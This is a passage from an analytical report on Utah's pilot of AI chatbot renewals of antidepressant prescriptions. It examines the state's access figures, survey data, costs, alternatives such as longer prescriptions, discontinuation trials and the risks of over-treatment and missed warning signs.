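A reader who saw Kious's and Torous's objections in five places had still heard from only two people, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. These articles do not quote a Utah psychiatric association, a pharmacy association or a patient group. The consumer organisation Public Citizen has attacked AI renewals, but its *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice* is about Doctronic. Opinion within Kious's own university also varies. Nina de Lacy, a physician there, wrote a commentary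 on Utah's approach to mental-health AI, which Huntsman Mental Health Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI* presents as pragmatic and forward-looking. The commentary concerns the state's wider rules, not Legion.

### What surveys have asked

The best evidence on psychiatrists' opinions is the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026), which more than 2,000 practising psychiatrists in the United States and Canada answered. It closed on 1 February, before Legion had its agreement. When asked about AI-assisted therapy and treatment, 40% called it riskier than traditional methods, 38% said it would make professionals more effective, and 23% were uncertain. The first two answers are compatible, since a treatment can be riskier and also save a clinician time. More than half thought AI would be useful in treating depression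 (54%) and anxiety (59%), the conditions Legion's drugs mostly treat, but 77% wanted mental-health apps to get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration.

The published results include no question about prescribing. In addition, 40% of respondents had not used AI in their practice, according to corrected figures in the American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026).

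Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up* reports a July poll that asked 116 American clinicians, none of them psychiatrists, whether AI recommendations should ever go straight to patients. 42% said a physician should always review them first, 49% would skip the review only in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9% would skip it in most situations. Supporters would say that renewing an antidepressant for a stable patient is low-risk, but Torous and Jalloh dispute that. The sample is small, and Sermo collected the responses in five hours.

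The physician Robert Pearl did poll his readers about Utah's pilot of AI renewals for patients with chronic disease. Nearly half supported it, some with reservations, and 11% opposed it entirely. People who read a doctor's writing on AI and choose to vote are probably keener on the technology than most. In January, the research firm SSRS polled 1,007 adults nationally and found that 42% were open to AI as part of their own care, down from 52% in 2024.

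In June, the Pew Research Center asked the public about the use of AI for refills, but only about disclosure. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 64% of 3,488 adults wanted to be told if AI was used to order refills from a pharmacy, and 81% if it was used for a diagnosis. Legion's opt-in rule would meet that demand. But Pew classed refills with scheduling, as an administrative task, while Legion's chatbot would decide whether a patient should stay on the drug. People who understood that might answer more as they did about diagnosis.

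## Whether renewals are the real obstacle to care

A person who needs an antidepressant must find a clinician who will take her, wait for a first appointment, stay in treatment, and renew the prescription whenever her refills run out. Legion's chatbot would directly handle only renewals. It could also help some people stay in treatment, because missing a renewal is one way patients drop out, and supporters expect the clinician time it saves to make it easier to find a clinician and get a first appointment. How much it improves access therefore depends on how many Utahns get stuck at renewal rather than earlier, and on how much clinician time renewals take.

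### Finding a clinician and getting seen

State auditors posed as patients to test how hard it is to find a clinician. For *A Performance Audit of Utah's Behavioral Health Workforce* (2025), the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General called 180 mental-health providers picked at random from the directories of six commercial health plans, which listed them as accepting new patients within 50 miles of Salt Lake City. The auditors classed 69% as "ghost providers", meaning that patients could not in practice see them. State-regulated commercial plans cover only 23% of Utahns, but the auditors had similar trouble with the plan for public employees, where 15 calls led to six available appointments.

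People who find a provider may still have to wait. In 2022, teenagers in the Salt Lake City area waited an average of four to six months to see a therapist, according to KSL NewsRadio's *New programs show promise in teen mental health crisis* (2026). By May 2026, after the state had spent millions of dollars on services and staff, many families reported waits of one to two months. Waits in rural areas were still much longer.

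The shortage is worst for people who need a hospital bed. Axios' *Winter blues intensifying Utah's mental health care shortage* (2025) reports that Utah's largest for-profit psychiatric hospital closed in 2024, eliminating 83 beds. The state hospital in Provo had money for 30 more beds from 2022 but could not immediately find staff to open them.

The chatbot would do nothing directly for any of these people, who need a clinician or a hospital bed and not a renewal.

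### Where the 500,000 comes from

The state gives no source for its figure of up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. The figure most likely comes from Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review, which, like the Office of AI Policy, is part of the Department of Commerce. The review office told legislators in November 2023 that at most 514,726 Utahns had an unmet need for care and that another 526,949 were already receiving it (*Periodic Review Behavioral Health*, 2023).

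The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) described the first group as people who needed services and "have not been able to get treatment". The review counted a broader group, using national surveys to estimate how many people had a mental-health or substance-use condition and no treatment for it, whether or not they had sought any. Its lower estimate counted people who felt they needed care and did not get it.

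| Group | Condition without treatment | Felt a need and went without |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, mental health | 300,698 | 172,000 |
| Adults, substance use | 135,000 | 5,805 |
| Children, mental health | 68,028 | 27,267 |
| Children, substance use | 11,000 | 473 |
| Total | 514,726 | 205,545 |

The data on adults date from 2018 and 2019, and Utah has grown since, but someone with both depression and a drinking problem could be counted twice. After adjusting for population growth and double counting, the review estimated 467,000 and 187,000. "Up to 500,000" is a fair rounding of the higher estimate, but the lower one is less than half as large.

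Very few of these people are likely to have a prescription that the chatbot could renew. The federal survey behind the adult figures counts taking prescription medication for one's mental health as treatment, according to the glossary in Mental Health America's *Mental Health in America*, which covers slightly earlier years. The 300,698 untreated adults should therefore include almost nobody who currently takes an antidepressant. Other figures in the table will include some exceptions. The 135,000 could include a man who is prescribed escitalopram but gets no help for his drinking, and the 172,000 might include a woman who takes an antidepressant but cannot find a therapist. But the chatbot doesn't provide the care that either of them lacks.

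The pilot's users would come almost entirely from people already in care, who included 436,000 adults receiving mental-health treatment. The review does not include the number who took a drug on Legion's list, but it is probably large, since medication is the most common form of behavioural-health treatment in the United States, according to the review. The pilot could be useful to many Utahns, but most of them are not counted in the state's figure.

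The review office itself used the estimate to argue for more workers. The law that followed in 2024 created new types of licence and an alternative route into some existing ones, according to *Behavioral Health Workforce Data-Driven Policymaking*, a case study from NASHP, an organisation that works with states on health policy.

### What a shortage area measures

State officials link the 500,000 to Utah's "designated mental health provider shortages", which cover 27 of its 29 counties. The federal government generally designates an area as having a shortage if it has at least 30,000 residents for each psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high, according to Becker's Behavioral Health.

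KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reports in its table *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* that the designated areas in Utah had 2,655,667 residents at the end of 2025. The state's figure of 500,000 therefore cannot be a count of people living in them. MacWaters's claim that the service would expand access for "hundreds of thousands of people in Utah who live in mental health shortage areas" doesn't match the federal count either.

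KFF's table lists the share of need met as 50.84% in Utah and 27.29% nationally. The Kansas Hospital Association's *HRSA Publishes Mental Health Provider Gap Quarterly Report* explains that the federal agency compares the number of practitioners in an area with the number that would bring it below the shortage threshold, so the figure doesn't mean that half of Utah's patients get the care they need. By this measure, Utah needs only 81 more practitioners. In its own review, the state called for about 8,000 more workers because it also counted therapists and support staff and tried to meet everyone's need for care.

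Neither number measures whether people can renew an antidepressant. In a county with no psychiatrist, a family doctor may prescribe and renew one without difficulty. The auditors found that a higher share of people in rural areas take medication for their mental health, while a lower share receive counselling or therapy. Supporters could take this as a sign that many rural Utahns would use the chatbot, but it also suggests that the biggest gap in rural care is therapy.

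### How a renewal ordinarily happens

When a patient's refills run out, the pharmacy usually asks the prescriber's clinic for a new authorisation, often electronically. A nurse or assistant may check the chart for the drug, the dose and the date of the last visit. A clinician then approves the request, refuses it or asks to see the patient first. If this happens on the same day, the patient may hardly notice. But a request can sit in an inbox, or the clinic may insist on a visit and have no free appointment for weeks. Drug Topics reports that pharmacies often spend hours contacting clinics about expired prescriptions.

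Kious described renewals as mostly free and easy, while Legion's founders described them as slow and costly. Neither side has said how often each is the case. Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2021), in *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, noted that "little research has focused on renewal practices", even though patients take most medicines on renewed prescriptions. They watched five doctors at Finnish public health centres renew prescriptions, which can show how doctors work but not how long patients in Utah wait.

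Both may be right, because Kious was speaking only about psychiatrists. According to the *Periodic Review*, primary care providers without specialised mental health training prescribe psychiatric medication more often than any other clinicians in the United States.

Some patients also lose their prescriber. A doctor may retire, or a patient may change insurance or move to Utah with two weeks of tablets left. These people have a prescription but nobody to renew it, and the auditors' calls suggest finding a new clinician could take a while. They have the strongest reason to use Legion's service, though the pilot's six-month rule means it could only help them temporarily. Supporters should estimate how many people are in this position.

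### How often people run out

The most relevant figures come from *Self-reported reasons for reducing or stopping antidepressant medications in primary care*, which analyzes the reasons given by patients in a long-running Australian study. Twenty-four said they had run out before filling a new prescription, and five said they couldn't reach their prescriber when they needed to. These were roughly 13% and 3% of about 180 people, a total inferred from the study's percentages.

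The chatbot would most clearly have helped the five. It might also have helped some of the 24, if they ran out because getting a renewal was a chore. It would not have helped the two who said they had used running out as a reason to stop for good. A larger group of 35 gave psychological or social reasons, often a wish to recover without medication. Everyone in the analysis had already reduced or stopped an antidepressant, so the analysis can't show what share of all patients run out.

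*What Are the Drug-Related Problems Still Faced by Patients in Daily Life?* recorded problems with all kinds of drugs at the pharmacy counter. In 64 cases (22%), the patient had not received the medicine. Some patients had forgotten to ask their doctor for a renewal or to collect what the doctor had prescribed. Others had trouble paying, or the pharmacy had none in stock. Faster approval would do little about most of these causes, although an app that reminded patients before they ran out might help those who forget.

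### What a gap in treatment does

Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea, insomnia, irritability and brief sensations like electric shocks, usually starting within a few days. The risk depends heavily on the drug. Of the drugs on Legion's list, fluoxetine leaves the body over weeks, so people often don't notice a short gap. Paroxetine and venlafaxine, also on the list, leave much faster, and some people feel unwell after missing a dose or two.

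In 2024 Jonathan Henssler and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that covered 79 studies. About 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant had at least one symptom of discontinuation, compared with about 17% of those who stopped a placebo. The difference suggests that the drug itself caused symptoms in roughly one person in seven. About 3% of those who stopped an antidepressant had severe symptoms.

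These figures are only a rough guide to the effects of a late renewal. The studies followed people who stopped taking the drug, whereas patients waiting for a renewal usually restart within days or weeks. Some study participants also tapered off the drug, which patients who run out have no chance to do. The other danger is that a patient's depression returns, which is more likely the longer the gap lasts and if the patient never restarts. The state is right that prompt renewals can prevent harm. How much harm the pilot would prevent depends on how many patients now go without tablets, and for how long.

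### Whose time a renewal would free

The state's argument for wider access depends on clinicians having more time for new patients. Interviews with doctors at MedStar Health, an American health system, in *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* give that argument some support. MedStar had remote nurse practitioners take over the refill requests that patients sent through its online portal. One doctor said that after about two weeks the change had "significantly decreased messages", and another called it "a life changer". Renewals were evidently a burden for these doctors, even if each took only a moment.

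Most of the mental health workers Utah lacks don't renew prescriptions. The review's estimate of 8,000 missing workers is made up of roughly 4,500 therapists, 2,500 support workers and 1,000 advanced specialists. The specialists include psychiatrists and psychiatric nurse practitioners, who prescribe, but also psychologists, who mostly do not. If a family doctor saves an hour a week on renewals, she may spend it on patients with diabetes or back pain, which would be worthwhile but wouldn't shorten the wait for a therapist.

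Paperwork may be a better target for automation than renewals. The review found that about 38% of work hours in Utah's behavioural-health workforce go to something other than patient care. Legion says on Y Combinator's site that its software already automates 95% of the administrative work in its own patient care. If that is true, similar software in other clinics might free more time than AI renewals would, without putting a chatbot in charge of any medical decision.

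### What $19 a month buys

Legion has advertised the service at $19 a month, or $228 a year. State officials say the service will make care more affordable, and it might for some patients. But the subscription doesn't replace the visits the pilot requires, two a year for nearly everyone.

Whether a patient saves money therefore depends on how often her own doctor wants to see her and what each visit costs. For illustration, the table uses $30 for an insured patient's share of a visit and $150 for the full price, though real prices vary widely.

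| Visits her doctor now requires | Visits with Legion | Change in yearly cost at $30 a visit | Change in yearly cost at $150 a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | Two | $258 more | $378 more |
| Two a year | Two | $228 more | $228 more |
| Four a year | Two | $168 more | $72 less |

A patient saves money only if her doctor insists on a visit every three months and she pays a high price for each. If she makes two fewer visits a year, she breaks even at $114 a visit. Some patients are in this position. Nearly two-thirds of Utahns get their behavioural-health coverage through private insurance, but only a quarter of the providers in a state survey accept it, according to the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General. About 8% of Utahns have no insurance.

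A patient who has to drive two hours and lose half a day's pay for each appointment might gladly spend $228 to avoid two of them. The subscription could also work out cheaper if Legion lets people join for a month, renew and cancel, because two renewals a year would then cost $38.

### Remedies without a chatbot

The simplest way to reduce renewals is to write longer prescriptions. A 30-day supply with five refills lasts six months, so it needs renewing twice a year. A prescriber can usually authorise a full year of a drug that is not a controlled substance, which halves the number of renewals at no cost. Some evidence for this comes from a change in the opposite direction. *From Paper to E-Prescribing of Multidose Drug Dispensing* describes pharmacies that had worked from a paper list renewed once a year. When a separate electronic prescription for each drug replaced the list, pharmacists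 reported more queries about renewals and more time spent on them.

Longer prescriptions have drawbacks. They don't help someone who has already lost her prescriber, and they can let a patient go a year without anyone asking how she is. Legion's service would check on patients more often than a doctor who writes a twelve-month prescription, because it would ask questions at each renewal and require a visit every six months. A clinician may also not want a patient with recent suicidal thoughts to keep 90 days of tablets at home, though shorter supplies with more refills avoid that problem.

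Pharmacists could also renew prescriptions, as Nau proposed, and some already help with renewals inside clinics. *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* describes a rural health clinic in Hilo, Hawaii, where pharmacists and their students handle renewal requests. Because they work for the same clinic as the prescriber, they can more easily check a patient's records and raise a problem. A retail pharmacist would see less of the chart. Many clinics have no pharmacist, however, and pharmacists who took on renewals would need time and payment for them.

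The nurse practitioners at MedStar do the work closest to what Legion proposes. They handle routine requests and leave controlled drugs and doubtful cases to the doctor, which is roughly the division in Legion's agreement. They also offer same-day or next-day appointments. One doctor said that the nurses also look back through the record and notice that a patient has not come in for a year and a half, or that her blood pressure was poorly controlled at the last visit. When Legion's chatbot has no records from the patient's own doctor, it would have to catch such problems from a label and a questionnaire.

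The evidence for the nurses is still thin because it consists of doctors' impressions, not measured waits or outcomes. Nurses also cost more per request than software, don't work around the clock, and are in short supply. If Legion's system handles requests as carefully as nurses do, it could serve far more people. But Utah's trial will not show whether the chatbot is better than a nurse or a longer prescription unless someone compares them.

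### What Utah could measure

Each month Legion must report how many renewals its system accepts and denies, how often physicians agree with it, and any complaints or harm to patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of these reports does not mention how long patients had been waiting or whether they had another way to get their drugs. Legion could find out by asking every new user a few questions:

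- Do you still have a clinician who prescribes this drug?
- Have you asked that clinician for a renewal, and when?
- Did the clinic ask you to book a visit, and what would it have cost?
- How many tablets do you have left?

If most users said their doctor would have renewed the prescription for free within two days, Kious would be right about the people the service attracts. If many had no prescriber or had already run out of medication, the founders would have a much stronger case.

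Pharmacy records can show when a patient's last refill ran out, when the pharmacy asked for a renewal and when the patient collected the next supply. The state could use them to measure gaps in treatment among people who take the drugs on Legion's list, including those who never sign up for its service. People who choose an AI service probably differ from those who don't, so simply comparing them would be misleading. But Legion has a waiting list, and if it offered places in random order, it could compare gaps among people who got in early with gaps among those still waiting.

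The effect on the wider shortage will be harder to detect. Suppose each renewal takes a clinician five minutes, a high estimate for a routine request. Handing the chatbot the 1,250 requests in the pilot's first two stages would then save about 104 hours statewide, or less than three weeks of one clinician's work. Even that saving would disappear at first, because clinicians have to review every one of those requests for Legion. To test the state's argument, researchers would need to record how much time clinics now spend on renewals and see whether clinics that hand them over to the chatbot take on more new patients.

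## Whether easier renewals would keep people on drugs too long

A late renewal can leave a patient without tablets she needs. An easy one can keep her on tablets she no longer needs, which is the danger Kious had in mind when he spoke of over-treatment. Put together from his remarks, Torous's and the published rules, the argument makes four claims:

1. Some patients on Legion's drugs would do as well on a lower dose or none.
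2. When a prescription runs out, the clinician who renews it sometimes notices this.
3. The chatbot would not notice, because it can only renew, refuse or hand over a request, and none of its published triggers concerns whether the patient still needs the drug.
4. Nothing else in the pilot makes up for the lost opportunity.

There is good evidence that some patients could stop taking their drugs, but much less that ordinary renewals identify them. Whether easier renewals would keep people on drugs too long depends mostly on the visit that Legion's patients must have every six months, which the published terms hardly describe.

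### Years on antidepressants

More than one in ten adults in high-income countries now take an antidepressant for depression, according to Kendrick, Stuart and colleagues (2024) in *Internet and Telephone Support for Discontinuing Long-Term Antidepressants*. They report a median treatment length of more than two years in the United Kingdom and more than five in the United States, though the American figure comes from a study published in 2014.

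Guidelines generally recommend much shorter treatment. According to *Increasing Prevalence of Long‐Term Antidepressant Use in Australia*, the usual advice for depression is 6 to 12 months, or longer for patients at high risk of relapse. Kendrick and colleagues describe these patients as those who have had repeated or severe episodes, or who still have some symptoms.

Many long-term users don't fit that description. Kendrick and colleagues cite a Dutch and an Australian survey in which 30% to 50% of long-term users had no evidence-based reason to continue, meaning that they did not meet the criteria for long treatment. The surveys don't show how many could stop without trouble, because some of these users would still relapse without the drug, and some who do meet the criteria might stay well without it.

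Staying on a drug unnecessarily matters more if the drug is doing harm. *Predicting intentions towards long-term antidepressant use*, a British survey, lists sexual problems, weight gain and emotional numbness among the possible long-term effects. In people over 65, it also links antidepressants to falls, strokes and low blood sodium. A 41-year-old with no side effects has less to gain from stopping than a 75-year-old who has started having falls.

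### The ANTLER trial

The best evidence on what happens when stable patients stop taking antidepressants comes from a British trial called ANTLER. The trial enrolled 478 patients who felt well enough to consider stopping, had been through at least two episodes of depression and had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months (Lewis, Marston and colleagues, 2021, *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care*). *Neuropsychological markers of antidepressant action*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that they came from 150 general practices and took citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine or mirtazapine, all of which are on Legion's formulary. Patients on sertraline took 100 mg, the same dose as the woman in eastern Utah.

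The researchers randomly assigned patients to stay on their drug or stop it. The trial's protocol, *A randomised controlled trial assessing the use of citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine*, describes a two-month taper for those who stopped, followed by an identical-looking placebo. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which.

| | Stayed on the drug | Tapered to placebo |
|---|---|---|
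| Patients | 238 | 240 |
| Kept to the assigned treatment | 70% | 52% |
| Relapsed within 52 weeks | 92 (39%) | 135 (56%) |
| No recorded relapse | 146 (61%) | 105 (44%) |

At any given point in the year, patients on placebo were about twice as likely to relapse as those who stayed on the drug (hazard ratio 2.06).

If 100 patients like these stop taking their drug, about 56 will relapse within a year. About 39 would have relapsed even on the drug, so stopping accounts for about 17 relapses, or one for every six people who stop. The other 44 will not relapse that year. Kious could argue that automatic renewals would have kept those 44 on a drug they didn't need. A supporter could answer that renewing everyone's prescription would have prevented about 17 relapses, some perhaps serious.

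Nobody can reliably predict which patients will relapse if they stop. The chatbot's questions about mood and side effects won't identify them, because everyone in the trial felt well at the start. A clinician can't be certain either, but she can ask how many episodes a patient has had and how bad they were, then discuss whether stopping is worth the risk. Gemma Lewis, who led the trial, told MDedge that "many patients can discontinue their antidepressants safely in primary care" if they taper (*Relapse risk increased with antidepressant discontinuation*).

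ANTLER provides less evidence about people who have been depressed only once. Their risk of relapse is generally lower, and guidelines advise stopping most clearly for this group. The trial may also have counted some withdrawal symptoms as relapses, since the two can look alike and both were common in the first 12 weeks after stopping. Nearly half of the placebo group did not keep to their assigned treatment, which makes the exact size of the difference less certain.

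### Stopping with help

The REDUCE trial, which Kendrick and colleagues ran in 131 British general practices, tested how to help people stop their drug, whereas ANTLER tested whether they still needed it. The 330 patients had no reason under guidelines to continue, were not currently depressed and wanted to stop. All could review their treatment with a doctor or nurse, and those in about half the practices also got an online guide and three phone calls from a psychological practitioner.

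After six months, 45.5% of patients with the extra support had stopped, compared with 41.9% of those who had only the review. The difference could easily be due to chance. Patients with support scored about one point lower on a 27-point depression scale, which is too little to matter much to most people. The review may therefore account for most of the stopping, although the trial had no group without one. Some patients later changed their minds or became unwell again. Of 75 who had stopped by six months and reported back at twelve, 21 had restarted.

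To recruit these patients, the practices wrote to 6,725 people, of whom 8.2% replied that they were interested and 4.9% enrolled. If patients who dropped out of the trial came off their antidepressant at the same rate as those who stayed, about 2% of everyone invited came off within six months. A letter about a research trial is easy to ignore, so a trusted doctor might persuade more people in person. But even a well-organised effort to find people who could stop would probably leave most of them on treatment.

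The risk of relapse also depends on how patients stop. A review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* combined 76 trials with more than 17,000 participants, most of them in trials on depression. Continuing at the usual dose roughly halved the risk of relapse compared with stopping abruptly. Tapering over more than four weeks with psychological support worked about as well as continuing. Slow tapering without that support was not clearly better than stopping abruptly, but the estimate was imprecise. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, the Dutch psychiatrist Christiaan Vinkers called the review the most comprehensive so far but warned that the certainty of its evidence was mixed.

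This is a problem for Utah, where therapists are the largest part of the shortage. Patients who get psychological support are the most likely to come off the drugs safely, but many Utahns can't find it. REDUCE offers some hope that a few phone calls and a website could provide part of that support cheaply, but it did not compare people who stopped with people who continued.

Less evidence supports taking a lower dose indefinitely, which Torous also had in mind. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* cites a meta-analysis of five trials in which reducing the dose raised the risk of relapse by 62% compared with keeping it the same. Of the five drugs in those trials, only paroxetine is on Legion's list.

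### Do doctors notice at renewal?

The over-treatment argument depends on some patients being able to stop their medication and on clinicians noticing those patients at a renewal. The research suggests that few clinicians notice them.

*‘Never change a winning team’*, an interview study of general practitioners, found that several asked patients on long-term antidepressants to come in at least once a year to confirm that they were still well. The doctors took a patient's good health as a sign that the drug was working and necessary, so they renewed it without considering whether the patient could stop. Legion's chatbot would renew prescriptions on much the same basis whenever its "few targeted questions", as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls them, turned up nothing wrong.

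Many patients don't get even a yearly review. *Predicting intentions towards long-term antidepressant use* reports that long-term users have few review consultations, and that the share of patients who get one falls with each year of treatment. In *The appropriateness of psychotropic medicines*, an interview study at an English substance misuse service, one man said that "you just become a repeat prescription" and could go a year without a review. Most of the other interviewees described regular reviews.

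Reminding doctors has not helped much either. Kendrick and colleagues mention two earlier trials in which researchers prompted family doctors to consider stopping patients' antidepressants. Only 6% to 7% of those patients stopped, compared with 8% of patients whose doctors got no prompt. Eveleigh, Muskens and colleagues, who ran one of the trials in the Netherlands, noted in *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication* (2017) that doctors are sometimes reluctant to withdraw the drugs and that patients often don't want to stop. If prompting doctors made no difference, an ordinary renewal request with no prompt to stop probably makes little difference either.

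Nearly all of this research comes from outside the United States. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that in American practice, a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue, with limited review of the individual patient. The office was defending Doctronic's pilot, so it had a reason to stress how little scrutiny ordinary renewals get, and it admits that precise national data are limited. It also concedes that whether a long-term drug still suits a patient can depend on changes in her mood or other conditions, which a single conversation with an AI system does not reliably capture.

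Kious thinks most psychiatrists probably renew prescriptions without an appointment, which makes his worry about over-treatment harder to defend. If he is right, psychiatrists seldom use renewals to rethink treatment, and few chances to do so would be lost if a chatbot took over. He could reply that a psychiatrist who knows a patient may remember, while approving the request, that they had planned to try a lower dose in the spring. Clinicians can also end up looking back through a patient's record because of a renewal, as the nurse practitioners at MedStar did, and Legion's chatbot may have no such record.

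Chatbot renewals would therefore mainly hurt patients whose clinicians use renewals to reconsider treatment. A patient whose doctor has renewed the same prescription for six years without a conversation would be no worse off with the chatbot, and might benefit from the visits that come with it.

### The six-month visit

Ten refills of a 30-day supply last about 300 days, so patients reach the six-month limit first. In practice, the pilot's safeguard against over-treatment is a visit twice a year.

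That is more often than the yearly reviews in the interview study, and far more often than many long-term users see anyone about their antidepressant. If the clinician used the visit to reconsider the drug, the pilot might even reduce over-treatment. But Hart reports only that patients must "check in with a healthcare provider". Neither TechRepublic's account of the agreement nor the state's summary lists any questions the clinician must ask about the length of treatment or about stopping.

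At the visit, the woman in eastern Utah might tell her doctor that she feels fine and the sertraline suits her. He would see no reason to change anything, and she would go back to the chatbot for another six months. The visit would count under the published terms, even though she told him nothing she hadn't already told the software. Kendrick and colleagues note that patients tend to assume they should continue indefinitely if their practitioner doesn't discuss stopping, so she is unlikely to raise it herself.

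At a visit to check whether she still needs the drug, her doctor would instead ask how many times she has been depressed, how severe it was and how long she has been well. He would tell her that she could try a lower dose, and explain roughly how likely a relapse is and what to do if one starts. She might well decide to stay on sertraline, and that would be a good outcome. Over-treatment is hard to avoid if nobody asks whether patients still need a drug, but a patient's choice to continue doesn't prove she is being over-treated.

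The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed such a requirement for Doctronic in the May memorandum. Patients on certain blood thinners would see a physician at about 90 days for a "continued-indication reassessment", a check that the reason for the drug still applies. Antidepressants carry less risk of sudden harm than blood thinners, which may explain the lighter rule for Legion. But the question of whether a patient still needs the drug comes up at least as often with antidepressants.

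The state's monitoring would probably not reveal over-treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires monthly reports that include concordance, or how often reviewing clinicians agree with the chatbot. But if the chatbot renews a drug that a patient no longer needs and the clinician would have done the same, the case counts as agreement. Measuring over-treatment would require other figures, such as how long each patient has taken the drug and how many discussed stopping at their six-month visit.

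### Easier to continue than to stop

The pilot's rules make continuing a drug much easier than reducing it, because any change of dose needs a clinician. A recent dose change also disqualifies patients from the service, so if the woman in eastern Utah began to taper, she would probably lose access to the chatbot, at least for a while. People often stick with whichever option takes less effort, which here is to keep taking the drug.

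There are good medical reasons for these rules. *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a guideline on depression, recommends tapering most antidepressants over several weeks or months while someone monitors the patient for discontinuation symptoms. A patient may have to return to the previous dose and then taper more slowly. The present rules leave this work to a clinician, and letting the chatbot do it would create new risks.

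Slow renewals are a poor way to get people off drugs, however. A patient who runs out stops abruptly, at a time not chosen for medical reasons, and she may be one of those who most need the drug. A delay might lead some patients to talk to their doctors about tapering, but it might cause others to relapse. Someone worried about over-treatment should want patients to have a planned conversation about stopping, which is compatible with renewing their prescriptions on time.

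Legion's chatbot could help start that conversation by asking how long a patient has taken her drug and whether anyone has discussed stopping it with her, then offering an appointment if she is interested. It could do this at every renewal, whereas a doctor might forget or run out of time. The disappointing results from prompting doctors are a reason for caution, but prompting patients might work differently, especially if it reached people who had already been wondering about stopping.

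Researchers in Australia are testing tools to help people stop taking antidepressants. Moura Ferreira, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice*, interviewed patients in the RELEASE trial, which gives people who have taken antidepressants for more than a year detailed tapering plans and other materials to help them stop. Kaylor-Hughes, Coe and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Online Support to Inform and Assist Antidepressant Deprescribing in Primary Care*, described the plan for a trial of WiserAD, an online tool. Both tools are meant for use alongside a general practitioner, so even good results would not show that a chatbot could manage a taper alone.

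### How each side gets paid

Legion's advertised fee of $19 a month gives it a financial reason to prefer continued treatment, because a patient who comes off her antidepressant no longer needs the subscription. A patient who subscribed for five years would bring in $1,140. This incentive is inferred from the price, and there is no evidence that the fee has influenced the design of Legion's software or the advice of its clinicians.

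Charging for each renewal would not remove the incentive to keep patients on drugs. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, so it too earns nothing from a patient who has stopped. The main difference is that a subscriber may keep paying in months when she requests no renewal.

Human clinics have incentives too. A clinic that charges by the visit gains by insisting on an appointment before each renewal, even when the patient is well and has nothing to discuss. Tapering can also bring in several paid visits, so in the short run such a clinic has less reason than Legion to avoid it, though it too may lose the patient once she has recovered. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that clinicians usually aren't paid for handling renewal requests sent by email. The quickest response is to approve the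 request, while asking whether the patient still needs the drug could lead to a long, unpaid exchange of messages.

Legion employs psychiatrists in its Texas clinic, so it could in principle offer supervised tapering in Utah for the same monthly price and keep earning from patients while they came off their drugs. The pilot's published terms don't require it to offer tapering.

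## Whether a chatbot can spot the patients who need a clinician

After the first 250 requests, a patient in Legion's pilot will reach a clinician between her six-monthly visits only if she asks for one, her pharmacist has doubts or the chatbot refers her. Legion's founders say on Y Combinator's site that clinicians will supervise "exceptions, ambiguity, and higher-complexity cases" while the AI handles the rest. This arrangement works only if the software can identify the cases that need a clinician.

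Kious told Hart that the chatbot might miss these patients if it asked the wrong question, or if a patient overlooked a side effect, answered inaccurately, or changed her answers until she got her tablets. Research on questionnaires supports some of these worries more than others. Standard questions detect returning depression fairly well but are much less reliable for suicide risk and mania. These questions can also pick up problems that doctors miss because they never ask about them.

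### What the system has to detect

Suppose the woman in eastern Utah renews her sertraline every month. In most months nothing will have changed, but the system has to detect when something has.

A patient's answers can reveal some problems better than others. She can easily report that her low mood is back, but she may not know she is pregnant for the first few weeks, and she might mistake early mania for unusually good spirits. A drug interaction may cause no symptoms. Paroxetine, for example, can make the breast-cancer drug tamoxifen less effective by blocking an enzyme that activates it. A patient taking both could feel well, so the system would need to know what else she takes.

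Returning depression will probably be the most common problem. In the ANTLER trial, 39% of patients who stayed on their antidepressant relapsed within a year, or about 4% a month. Those patients had a history of repeated depression or long-term antidepressant use, so the rate among Legion's users may be lower.

Researchers judge a screening test by its sensitivity, the share of people with a problem whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the problem whom it clears. Brooke Levis and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression*, pooled data on about 17,000 people who had filled in this common nine-question depression form. Checked against careful diagnostic interviews, the form had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85% at the usual cut-off of 10 points out of 27. A patient whose score rose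 from 2 to 8 would still fall below that cut-off, so a good system would also compare her answers with her earlier ones.

### Fixed rules and a language model

A system like Legion's can combine two kinds of software. Fixed rules give the same result every time. For example, if the patient ticks "pregnant", the request goes to a clinician. A language model can interpret ordinary sentences and generate follow-up questions, but it may respond differently to two wordings of the same problem.

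Legion's system appears to use both a language model and fixed rules. According to Pennic, patients must be told they are dealing with generative AI, which suggests a language model conducts at least part of the conversation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes "hard stops" and "conservative eligibility gates", which sound like fixed rules. In its FAQ, the office says a clinical AI tool must be unable to continue once one of its stopping conditions is met.

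The public summaries do not explain which part of the system decides that a condition has been met. Suppose a patient types, "Some mornings I wish I hadn't woken up." If the system also makes her answer a yes-or-no question about suicidal thoughts, a rule can act on a "yes" however the model classified her sentence. If the system relies on the model alone, the hard stop works only when the model classifies the sentence correctly.

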